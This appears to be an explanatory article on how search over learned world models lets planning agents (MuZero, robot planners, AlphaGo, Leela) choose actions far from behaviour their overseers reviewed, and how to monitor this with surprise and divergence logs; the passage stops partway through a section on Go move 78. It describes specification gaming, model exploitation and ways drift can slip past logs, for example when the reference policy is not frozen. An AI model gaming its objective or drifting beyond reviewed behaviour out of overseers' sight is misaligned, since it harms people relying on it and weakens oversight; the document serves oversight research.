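# How search over learned world models changes what human overseers must catch

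## Agents that plan with a learned model, and what their overseers have reviewed

A planning agent is an AI system that compares the predicted results of several possible actions before it takes one. The predictions come from a world model, a program that has learned from data what tends to follow a given action. Engineers have built such agents to play board games, steer robot arms, drive simulated cars and operate websites. An agent's overseers are the people, or systems acting for people, who judge its behaviour and can correct or stop it. They mostly come to trust an agent by watching what it ordinarily does. Search, the step in which the agent generates and compares candidate actions, can find actions very different from that ordinary behaviour, because it can go through more possibilities in a few seconds than the overseers will ever watch. How different those actions are, and what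 the overseers then have to catch, depends on how the agent's parts work together.

### The four parts

A warehouse robot has to move a cardboard box from a shelf to a pallet by the loading door. It chooses actions using a *policy*, usually a neural network. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. The robot's policy might give 90% to gripping the sides of the box, just under 10% to gripping it from above, and 0.01% to knocking it off the shelf onto the conveyor belt below. Engineers commonly train a policy to copy demonstrations, here recordings of workers steering the arm by remote control. A policy can run the robot by itself, without explicitly forecasting the consequences of its actions.

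The *world model* takes the camera image and a proposed movement and predicts what comes next, such as the box in the gripper, tilted, or on the belt. Some world models predict an image, while others predict a list of numbers that represents the scene but that people can't read directly.

An *evaluator* then scores the predicted result. The robot's evaluator could measure the distance between the box's predicted position and the pallet. Other agents use a reward function, a model of human approval, or a value network, which estimates how well things will turn out in the long run.

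*Search* generates candidates, runs each through the world model, collects the scores and keeps the best. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the search proposes, and the *search budget* is the number of candidates, simulations or rounds it may use for one decision. Many searches start from the *policy prior*, the probabilities the policy gives to actions before any search, and try the actions with high probabilities first.

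*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a single model that can either act directly as a policy or plan by scoring sampled actions with its own predictions. Overseers need to test both modes, because tests of one do not cover the other.

### Three uses of a world model

The warehouse robot could train inside its world model before deployment, then act on the improved policy without searching. The Dreamer agents work this way. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of Minecraft recordings. The policy first imitated the recorded play, then improved by trial and error inside the world model. It obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having played the real game during training. The trial and error was meant to take the policy beyond the strategies in the recordings, so unfamiliar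 behaviour can arise even without search. Hafner and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the imitating policy and penalised the new policy for diverging from it.

This arrangement helps overseers because the results of practice are already in the policy when testing begins, and the policy people test is the one that later acts. Overseers lack this assurance with a robot that searches while it works, because it may choose an action that never appeared in testing. Its engineers can also raise the search budget after the tests without retraining anything.

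MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, searches a tree of possible futures before each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it no knowledge of how the games work and had it learn to predict them. The search starts from the current position and follows one line of hypothetical moves at a time, using a formula to balance moves that the policy prior favours against moves that have scored well so far. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the value network estimates the result from there, and the search uses that estimate to update the score of every move on the line. MuZero repeats this 800 times for each board-game move and 50 times for each Atari decision, then chooses a move based on how often the lines went through it.

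MuZero's predicted positions are internal numbers, and nothing in training requires them to match the real board, so an overseer cannot simply look at them to see the future on which a choice was based. Training also pushes the policy's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and on Atari games MuZero played well even with its policy alone. A move that was improbable early in training may be routine by the end, so "unusual for the policy" is meaningful only if we specify which version of the policy we mean.

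Robot planners more often work by sampling. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner that comes with DINO-WM, a world model for simulated navigation and pushing tasks. The planner uses the cross-entropy method. To push a T-shaped block into place, it draws 300 random plans, runs each through the world model, keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 around those. It does this for 30 rounds, so it predicts 9,000 futures to produce one plan.

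*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to real robot arms. Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned the effects of arm movements from under 62 hours of robot video, and its evaluator compares the predicted scene with a photograph of the goal. The system plans for 16 seconds, carries out only the first action, then takes a new image and plans again. In two laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

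Neither of these planners has a policy. Their candidates start as random movements, so nothing built into the search favors what a human operator would have done. In a warehouse robot built this way, the search could start from a shove as easily as from a grip. Assran and colleagues did cap each movement at about 13 cm, because larger ones are relatively *out of distribution* (unlike the world model's training data). *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several agents acting together, instead takes all candidates from a frozen policy and uses the world model only to rank them. Its search can still pick a rare action, but only one that the policy proposed.

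Language-model agents often use the same network for nearly every part of planning. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a common approach in which the language model is both the policy that suggests actions and the world model that predicts their results. If the robot's controller were such an agent, it would write "the box is now on the pallet" for one candidate action and "the box has tipped over" for another, then rate each description. Errors in proposing, predicting and scoring would then have a common source, so one stage would be a poor check on another.

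Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested how much these predictions help agents choose actions. They gave three open models 1,590 decisions in a household text game and changed only the note describing each candidate action's outcome. Notes with the true outcome raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points, while notes the models wrote themselves changed it by at most 1.2 points. Over whole games, though, self-written predictions raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though two thirds of the objects it predicted finding were not there. Notes that only recalled what the agent had already seen produced two thirds of that gain. Such an agent's forecast therefore restates its existing beliefs, which is useful to an overseer but is weak evidence that the action will work.

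Of these uses, training is the furthest along in practice as of late 2026. The blogger kashyap7x writes in *World Modeling for Physical AI* that deployed driving systems rely on reconstructed and perturbed scenes to train and test policies, and that NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo have unveiled simulators that generate the sensor data outright. The essay presents planning with a world model in the car itself as a research direction. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes recent work in the wider field as mainly improving the policy during training, after which the policy runs without the world model.

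In robotics, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls planners the least mature kind of system and places almost all demonstrations in heavily constrained laboratory setups. World Labs builds simulated worlds, so it has an interest in that ranking, and it counts any system that outputs actions as a planner, but the published robot results fit its description. Board games are the large exception, since players have used engines that search ahead daily for years, but most of those engines use the exact rules rather than a learned model that could be wrong. A growing number of research agents, many of them for web browsing, use language models to look ahead. Evidence about overseeing search in the physical world therefore comes mostly from experiments, and overseers still have time to settle their methods.

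### What overseers have reviewed

*Reviewed behaviour* is the set of situations and actions that overseers have examined and accepted in training, testing or use. For the warehouse robot, engineers choose the demonstrations from which the policy learns. Raters may watch pairs of short clips and choose the handling they prefer, much as people rate a language model's answers. Testers read logs of trial shifts. A supervisor may also approve a plan before the robot starts, such as "lift the box, carry it down aisle 3, set it on the pallet", but without reviewing the individual arm movements.

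Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that logs of competent driving rarely contain failures, so a world model trained on them has little data on what follows a mistake. The overseers have seen the same logs. They would most like to rely on the model's predictions for actions they have no experience of, but the model often has no data on those actions either, so its predictions are least reliable there.

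Test logs support narrower conclusions than they seem to. The blogger kashyap7x reports that a driving policy trained with a system called World Engine covered 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a manual intervention. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, a clean run of that length is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 67 kilometres. A log is also evidence only about the whole agent that produced it, including its search method. Yin and colleagues changed only how the search drew its candidates, keeping the three world models, their evaluators and their search budgets the same, and failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. The change helped in this case, but a tester who had approved the agent with the old search would not have tested the new one.

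The main trouble is with a *low-prior action*, one that a stated reference policy gives a very small probability. Suppose overseers review 2,000 decisions the robot's policy has made about boxes like this one, and the policy has a one in ten thousand chance of knocking the box off the shelf in each decision. The overseers have only an 18% chance of seeing this happen, so they may well find nothing wrong. If a search then draws 9,000 candidates from the same policy for each decision, as many as the DINO-WM planner examines for one plan, there is a 59% chance that at least one candidate knocks the box off. If the evaluator scores that action highest whenever it appears, the robot will knock the box off in more than half of its decisions.

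The review covered the policy's actions in proportion to how often the policy takes them, but the search selects by score, so even a careful review could miss an action the search would choose. With ten candidates instead of 9,000, the chance of including such an action would be about one in a thousand, so a small search over a policy's own proposals mostly stays within what was reviewed. A planner without a policy has no such limit, and how far it strays depends on details of the search. In one of Yin and colleagues' comparisons on the block-pushing task, 35.4% of the five-step movements left the range of the training data under one search method and 0.7% under another.

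### Three explanations of an unexpected action

The robot's search produces a plan to knock the box onto the belt. The plan's predicted score is excellent, but no worker did this in a demonstration. The supervisor has to decide how to judge the plan.

Dropping the carton onto the belt may be a better plan than people had thought of, because the drop is short, the carton is sturdy, and the belt already runs to the loading door. People use search to find plans like this, and the usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

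Or the world model may be wrong. It learned from boxes that workers lifted, and it predicts that a box will land upright when the real box would tip and jam the belt. Choosing a plan because of such an error is called *model exploitation*. This doesn't require bad luck, because a search that takes the highest predicted value tends to select candidates whose value the model overestimates, as Qu and colleagues explain.

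Chen and Chen recorded a case in which an agent stood at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without any prediction, the agent correctly rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34 out of 9. It then predicted that going to the garbage can, where it already stood, would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47 and made it the top-rated action. With the true outcome, "Nothing happens", the move's rating was 5.04. Longer plans can also be overrated. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that plans in the board game Diplomacy looked more successful inside a language model than in the real game engine when the model did not know the other players' orders.

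The remaining possibility is that the objective is wrong. Suppose the box lands upright, as predicted, but the glasses inside it break. The evaluator measured only the distance to the pallet, so the breakage did not affect the plan's score. Zhu notes that a robot's reward may include task success, time, energy use and safety. The search can choose a plan that sacrifices anything the designers leave out. Scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want is called *specification gaming* or reward hacking.

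A value network has features of both of these last two, since it is part of the evaluator but also makes forecasts. When it predicts a win and the game ends in a loss, the mistake belongs with world-model errors, because the actual result reveals it. Results reveal a wrong objective only if somebody checks what the objective leaves out.

Two explanations can hold at once. The drop may really be the fastest way to the door, though no one had noticed, and still break the glasses. Or the world model may fail to predict that the carton will tip, while the evaluator ignores the damage. A trial with an empty carton would then reveal the jam, and engineers could retrain the world model on it. Because the evaluator would still ignore damage, the retrained robot would look for a drop that lands the carton upright, and the glasses would still break.

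## Measuring how far search departs from reviewed behaviour

A supervisor who finds the plan to knock the box onto the belt will want to know how often the search will produce such plans and how far they are from anything the overseers have accepted. Both can be quantified, and both depend mostly on where the search gets its candidates. If it draws many candidates from a policy and keeps the best, a rare action can become common. MuZero's tree search, at its published budget, usually won't examine an action to which the policy gives a very small probability. A planner that starts from random movements has no policy to constrain it, so it routinely departs from reviewed behaviour.

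### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose the evaluator overrates one candidate in 1,000 by enough that it outscores all the others. An agent that draws a single candidate and acts on it picks an overrated one 0.1% of the time. An agent that draws 100 and acts on the highest-scoring one picks an overrated one whenever the 100 include any, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. With 1,000 candidates, the probability is 63%. The policy, the world model and the evaluator are the same in all three cases.

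By the same reasoning, keeping the best of n candidates can't make an action more than n times as likely as it was under the policy that proposed it. If testers review 2,000 of the policy's decisions and never see a certain action, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.15%. A search over ten candidates could then choose the action in at most 1.5% of decisions, and a search over 100 in at most 15%. With about 670 candidates or more, this upper limit passes 100%, so the clean review no longer limits how often the search could choose the action.

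This ceiling holds when candidates are sampled from the reviewed policy in a single round. After its first round, the cross-entropy method samples candidates from a distribution that nobody reviewed.

### How MuZero's search treats an improbable move

Tree search spends its budget less evenly. At each step of a simulated line, MuZero follows the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × C

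Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the move's prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number that continued with move a. The second term is therefore a bonus proportional to the prior. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits others. C is the weight of the bonus relative to Q(a). Schrittwieser and colleagues set it to 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which starts at 1.25 and reaches about 2.5 after 50,000 simulations.

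In an example position, the favourite move has a prior of 0.6, a strange move has a prior of 0.0001, and the other moves are poor enough to ignore. If the two moves have equal values, the search keeps visiting the favourite until the favourite's bonus falls below the strange move's. Since √N and C are the same for both, this happens when 0.6 / (1 + N) drops below 0.0001, after about 6,000 simulations. If the strange move's value starts 0.05 lower, its bonus must exceed the favourite's by more than 0.05, and the first visit comes after about 50,000 simulations. With C fixed at 1.25 instead of set by the published formula, that visit would come after about 172,000.

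Both cases overstate how easily search reaches the strange move. In MuZero, an untried move starts with a value of zero, the bottom of the scale. In an even position, where the favourite is worth 0.5, the strange move would get its first visit after about 950,000 simulations. With MuZero's usual 800 simulations, a move in such a position needs a prior of roughly 1.4% to get one visit. One visit also isn't enough for the agent to play the move, because MuZero chooses by visit counts. If the search first tried a strange move at simulation 6,000 and found it excellent, the move would need about 6,000 more visits to overtake the favourite.

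So this kind of tree search promotes actions with moderately low priors, but not very low ones unless the budget is enormous. During training games, the developers also add random noise to the priors in the current position, so the search occasionally tries an improbable move that it would otherwise skip.

### Surprise and divergence

Overseers can log two quantities for every decision. The first is the *surprise* of the chosen action, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a reference policy gives it, measured in nats. Under the warehouse robot's policy, gripping the sides of the box (90%) has a surprise of 0.1 nats, gripping it from above (just under 10%) has 2.3 nats, and knocking it off the shelf (0.01%) has 9.2 nats. Engineers can calculate beforehand that the robot's surprise will average 0.33 nats if it follows this policy without search. If the average over a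 shift is well above that, either the search or a change in the robot's surroundings is moving it away from the behaviour the overseers reviewed.

Surprise adds up over the steps of a plan, so length alone can make a plan look strange. Twenty steps, each with a probability of one half, add up to 13.9 nats, more than a single shove off the shelf. A log should therefore keep the largest single-step surprise as well as the total. Arm movements vary continuously, so the policy gives them a probability density, whose value depends on the units of measurement. It is therefore easier to record the share of reviewed movements that were at least as surprising.

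The measure is unreliable in situations unlike the policy's training data, because the policy's probabilities are unreliable there. A series of movements that each look ordinary can bring the robot into such a situation. Overseers therefore need a separate record of how far the situation is from those they reviewed.

The second quantity is the *divergence* between the policy prior and the search result (the share of visits or selections that each action received). It can reveal a shift before the agent acts on it. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is an average of the log ratio between the two probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the weights. A search could move 40 percentage points from gripping the sides of the box to gripping it from above, or it could move them to knocking the box off.

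| Where the 40 points go | Share of probability moved | KL, weighted by the prior | KL, weighted by the search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping from above | 0.40 | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Knocking the box off | 0.40 | 0.53 nats | 3.02 nats |

The share of probability moved (the total variation distance) is the same in both cases. The version weighted by the prior barely distinguishes them, because it gives almost no weight to an action that the policy almost never takes. Overseers who want an alarm for strange actions should log the version weighted by the search result.

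Researchers often use the other version, for good mathematical reasons. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares in a search like MuZero's approximate the solution to a simpler problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

average value under y − λ × KL(prior, y)

where the prior supplies the weights in the KL term. The factor λ is the strength of the prior's pull, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. On that approximation, a budget 100 times larger weakens the pull tenfold. With MuZero's slowly growing C, going from 800 simulations to 80,000 weakens it between four and five times. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of the solution as the distribution at which value plus bonus comes out equal for every action.

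The exact solution and the real search can differ greatly on a move with a very low prior. Suppose a position has two moves with priors of 0.9999 and 0.0001, and the improbable one is worth 0.1 more. At 800 simulations, the exact solution gives the improbable move more than half of the probability, because the penalty puts almost no weight on that move. The real search gives it nothing, because it never visits the move and so never measures its value. Grill and colleagues point out that some actions need a large budget to get even one visit. They proposed an agent that acts on the exact solution, and it did better than the original when budgets were small. The prior in such a search mainly controls which actions the search examines, and has little influence over an action that the search has examined and scored highly. A change that makes the search examine more actions, such as a larger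 budget or an extra source of candidates, can therefore alter the agent's behaviour abruptly.

One measurement per decision is therefore not enough. Engineers can rerun the search on stored decisions at several budgets, say 50, 800 and 10,000 simulations, and record the surprise and divergence at each, along with the smallest budget at which the final choice appears. If the choice at the budget planned for deployment differs from the choice at the budget testers used, the tests did not cover the choice the system would make in deployment.

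### Rare actions and bad forecasts

Surprising actions give overseers more reason to worry when the forecasts behind them are less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test of MuZero's world model, found larger errors in predicted reward for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of the game Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From situations that the agents reached in play, they tried every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two. They compared the reward that the world model predicted for each sequence with the reward that the real environment gave, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The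 error grew as sequences became less likely in all three environments, and this trend seemed to strengthen with training.

He and colleagues then removed the search's guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the world model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search in the real environment. With the learned prior restored, search improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. In Cart Pole they also measured the divergence between the prior and the search's visits. Divergence was lower with the learned prior than with the uniform one, and forecasts along the simulated lines were more accurate, because the learned prior steered the search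 towards familiar actions, which the model predicted well.

The environments were small and had no chance events, and MuZero's model learns only to predict rewards, values and policies. He et al. suggest that models trained to predict what the agent will observe may generalise better. Still, given this result, overseers can also use surprise to judge how far to trust a plan's predicted score. An excellent score is less credible when the plan's surprise is 9 nats than when it is 1, and an overseer can see this before anything has gone wrong.

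In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much MuZero gains from searching when it chooses an action. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. On a scale where an untrained policy scored 0% and full MuZero 100%, agents that searched during training but then acted on the policy alone reached a median of 90.3%. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search at decision time added 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, benefited strongly. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that in many standard tasks it may be sensible to skip search after training to save computation. That would also help overseers, as it does with the Dreamer agents. But a small average gain doesn't prove that agents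 behave similarly with and without search, because two agents can earn the same score with quite different actions.

In another of their tests, the agents used breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn however unlikely the policy is to take it, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, where the agent has five possible actions, trying each once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. Performance also collapsed when the agents planned with the real simulator, so errors in the world model can't explain the result. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to the value network, which is more likely to be badly wrong about actions the policy seldom takes. A perfect world model would not by itself make a search safe to use far from reviewed behaviour.

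Larger search budgets have had mixed results. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched a search that used the true rules, even with about 100 times more search time than in training. On Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, repeated the tests with newly trained models. More simulations helped in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

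Guei and colleagues also trained a network to turn MuZero's internal numbers back into pictures, which let them inspect the futures it was comparing. A Gomoku search included positions that can't occur in the game. In one, a stone had been placed on an occupied point, and in others play continued after somebody had won. The share of positions beyond the end of the game grew with the search budget. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurry. Play did not suffer, because in Gomoku the value estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end, and in Go over- and underestimates largely cancelled out when the search averaged them. When a search departs from familiar situations, overseers therefore have a reason to check its forecasts, but the forecasts may still be accurate.

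The prior can also come from outside the planning agent. *PriorZero* (2026) adds a language model's action probabilities to the start of a MuZero-style search in the text adventure Zork. In one recorded game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured north, but the language model put most of its probability on west, towards the hallway, and the combined search went west. Early in training, the agent with this prior concentrated its search visits on fewer actions than a comparable agent without it. Later, its visits were more spread out than the other agent's, while its score stayed higher. Concentration of visits is therefore a poor substitute for divergence, because it doesn't show which actions the search has moved towards.

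### Planners that start from random movements

Many robot planners have no policy prior that could be logged. They draw their first candidates from the same Gaussian (bell curve) in every situation. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The training data contain coordinated steps that suit the robot's current pose, while a random candidate sends each joint an unrelated command at every moment. The world model then has to predict the result of twitching, which is rare in its training data. The paper calls this difference between the planner's samples and the model's training data the *sampling-prior mismatch*.

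They also give a bound on the damage. For the planner's first candidates and a single prediction step,

average error on candidates ≤ average error on training actions + B × √(KL / 2)

where B is the largest error possible and KL is the divergence from the training actions to the planner's starting distribution. At 2 nats the last term already equals B, so beyond that point the bound guarantees nothing. The remedy in *Skill-JEPA* is to learn a code for short action sequences, which the authors call skills. Training pushes the codes towards the same Gaussian that the planner draws from, and a decoder turns each code into movements that suit the current situation. Without this push, the codes for four tasks were between 3.5 and 12.6 nats away from the planner's Gaussian. With it, the distance was below a thousandth of a nat.

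The planner, the data and the basic network design stayed the same, and only the action space changed. Across three world models and four standard tasks, success with ordinary actions fell from 87% for goals 20 steps away to 42% for goals 80 steps away. With skills it fell from 92% to 62%. In a maze for the four-legged robot, skills raised success at two cells' distance from 0.4% to 38%. The new models were mostly more accurate than the old on the candidates that the planner proposed. They were no more accurate on the training data, so a better model of that data does not explain the gain.

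When the researchers pooled all situations, the ordinary actions already matched the Gaussian's mean and variance, but planning with them still failed more often. A pooled comparison can show a perfect match even when nearly every candidate is unsuitable for its situation, so overseers who log divergence should compare actions situation by situation. The bound also covers only the first candidates, and further rounds of refinement can move the planner away from them. On a navigation task with goals 80 steps away, drawing skills once and keeping the best candidate succeeded in 94% of trials, while several rounds of the cross-entropy method over the same skills succeeded in 69%.

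The usual accuracy test, which measures prediction error on held-out expert data, does not detect this problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with models trained for a navigation task and a block-pushing task, using the cross-entropy method to plan. Prediction error on the expert data had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with planning success, while accuracy on situations the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62. Three block-pushing models that differed only in random seed had similar held-out errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%.

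In their theory, the chosen plan's true cost can exceed the best candidate's by up to twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost, since the chosen plan may look better than it is and the best one worse. An average over the data is the wrong measure because that gap may lie far from any data. The experiment used only three seeds per setting, and You et al. report that picking models by the new accuracy score worked no better than picking them by success. The score helps identify where to measure, but the evidence does not yet support using it as a safety test.

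For planners like these, engineers have to build the reference separately, for example by training a policy to copy the reviewed demonstrations and using it only to calculate surprise. Another option is to let a policy propose the candidates. In the robot planner *WorldPlanner* (2025), a learned policy generates the short movement at every branch of the search tree. Rare proposals can still accumulate over successive branches. With ten proposals at each of three branches, the tree holds 1,000 paths, and by the best-of-n ceiling, search could make a rare path up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the policy.

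### Why the reference must stay frozen

All these measures compare the agent with a reference policy, and that policy changes when it is trained on search results, as in MuZero. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that when the search relies on approximate values, a better score in the search doesn't guarantee a better outcome in reality. So the policy can learn the search's mistakes along with its discoveries.

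Suppose the robot's search gives 60% of its visits to knocking the box off the shelf. Before training on this result, the policy gives the action a probability of 0.0001, a surprise of 9.2 nats. If training succeeds, the probability rises to about 0.6 and the surprise falls to 0.5. The behaviour is as strange as before, but a log that uses the current policy as its reference now shows nothing unusual. Comparing each version with its predecessor doesn't solve the problem. If eight successive updates each triple the action's probability, it climbs from 0.0001 to 0.66, but each update lowers its surprise by only about 1.1 nats. Comparing the final policy with a frozen copy of the original shows the total change of 8.8 nats.

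In chess, a network trained on the results of search can play strongly without searching. The engine Leela Chess Zero plays by tree search, and its developers train its policy network on the search's visit counts. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network with the search switched off. It chose each move in one pass and reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The paper also cites a network by Ruoss and colleagues that arguably approaches grandmaster level without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later tested Leela's network with some randomness in the opening moves and measured ratings between about 2100 and 2300, which is lower but still strong.

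The network seems to have learned part of the search procedure as well as its results. Jenner and colleagues trained a simple program to read the network's internal activity on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that it solves. The program identified the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information, they deleted a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut the probability of the right move from, for example, 50% to 18%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several alternative lines,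 though this varies greatly with the position. Switching off an agent's search therefore doesn't restore the policy that existed before training on search, and a logged search budget of zero isn't evidence that the agent acts without looking ahead.

The policy has absorbed only part of what search finds, and what it misses follows a pattern. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Of these, 87% involved sacrifices, and in 68% the network ended up preferring a quiet move. The part of the network that estimates who will win rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of cases. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to counter its preference for safe play, it recovered 72% of the solutions. They also report that search would give almost all its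 visits to the right move, and the policy trains on those visits. With search switched on, Leela would therefore play sacrifices that its policy alone avoids, and someone who had reviewed only the policy's games would have seen fewer sacrifices than Leela plays with search.

Overseers can separate these effects by calculating surprise twice, once with the current policy and once with a frozen one. If an action is surprising under both, the search found it during this decision. If it is surprising only under the frozen policy, the current policy has already learned it through training, and cutting the search budget will not remove it. The frozen policy should be the exact version that the overseers reviewed, with its identity recorded in the log. To measure how far an agent has moved from human practice, they also need a policy trained only on human behaviour, like the network that gave AlphaGo's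 move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand. When overseers review and accept a newer version, it can become the reference for later decisions, but they should keep the older one too so that they can measure how far the agent has moved over several rounds of approval.

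## What Go and chess engines show about judging unexpected moves

Move 37 is the best-known case of a search choosing an action that a policy trained on human behavior would almost never choose. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it in March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Two games later, Lee played an equally improbable move, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Players have since had ten years and much stronger programs to check both moves, so we can compare experts' judgments at the time with their judgments now.

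### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. On turn 37 AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. White can answer by taking territory along the fourth line, which players at the time thought was too much to give away so early. Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, reports that the move felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the Go players in the room.

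The one-in-ten-thousand figure comes from Google DeepMind's project history, *AlphaGo*, which gives those odds for anyone using the move. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the October 2015 version of AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, and the version that faced Lee had a similar design. AlphaGo's move probabilities came from a policy network that DeepMind trained to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions kept out of training, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time. That result is weak evidence about the accuracy of its very small probabilities, so the figure is better read as "people almost never play this" than as exact odds.

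DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet the search worked better when the original supplied the policy prior. Silver and colleagues attribute this to people considering a diverse range of promising moves, while the stronger copy concentrates on a single best one. DeepMind also used 30 million positions from the copy's games to train AlphaGo's value network. Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that a much simpler policy played to the end. This version beat those that used only the estimate or only the game result.

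The human-trained policy counted heavily against move 37, but the predicted results outweighed it. AlphaGo's selection rule resembles MuZero's, under which a move with a prior this low may need thousands of simulations before the search first tries it. A distributed version of AlphaGo described in the paper ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, so it should easily have been able to run that many. A much smaller search would probably never have tried the move.

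Search often overrules the policy. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, studied this with KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. On the turn of move 37, the divergence between KataGo's policy and its search grew as the search got longer, apart from some instability at the start. With their strongest network, policy and search had the same first choice in 58% of positions in AlphaGo's second game, and in 61% to 64% in three other games, one of them from 1846. An overseer who examined every move on which search changed the policy's first choice would therefore have to examine about two in five. Selecting only moves with a very low prior would leave far fewer to examine.

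Expert opinion of the game soon improved. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) collected reactions after each game. Michael Redmond, an American professional, called the second game beautiful and innovative, while the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes under time pressure. Lee said the move changed his view of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

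The evidence supports the view that move 37 was very good and that experts who disliked it at first were wrong, but the move did not win the game by itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay from the time of the match, cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, while AlphaGo's own estimate reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo. The essay asks who, other than AlphaGo, could settle the disagreement. Three years later, the review site AI Sensei ran another Go engine, KataGo, on the game. According to its *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same move. DeepMind's chief executive still makes a stronger claim for the move. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presents it as the turning point and credits this "single creative play" with showing AI's potential.

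### Move 78 and other moves that looked wrong

Lee Sedol had already lost the match when, on move 78 of game four, he wedged a white stone between two black ones. DeepMind puts the odds of that move being played at one in ten thousand, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in game two. AlphaGo had held a strong position until then, but it made a mistake on move 79, and Lee won the game.

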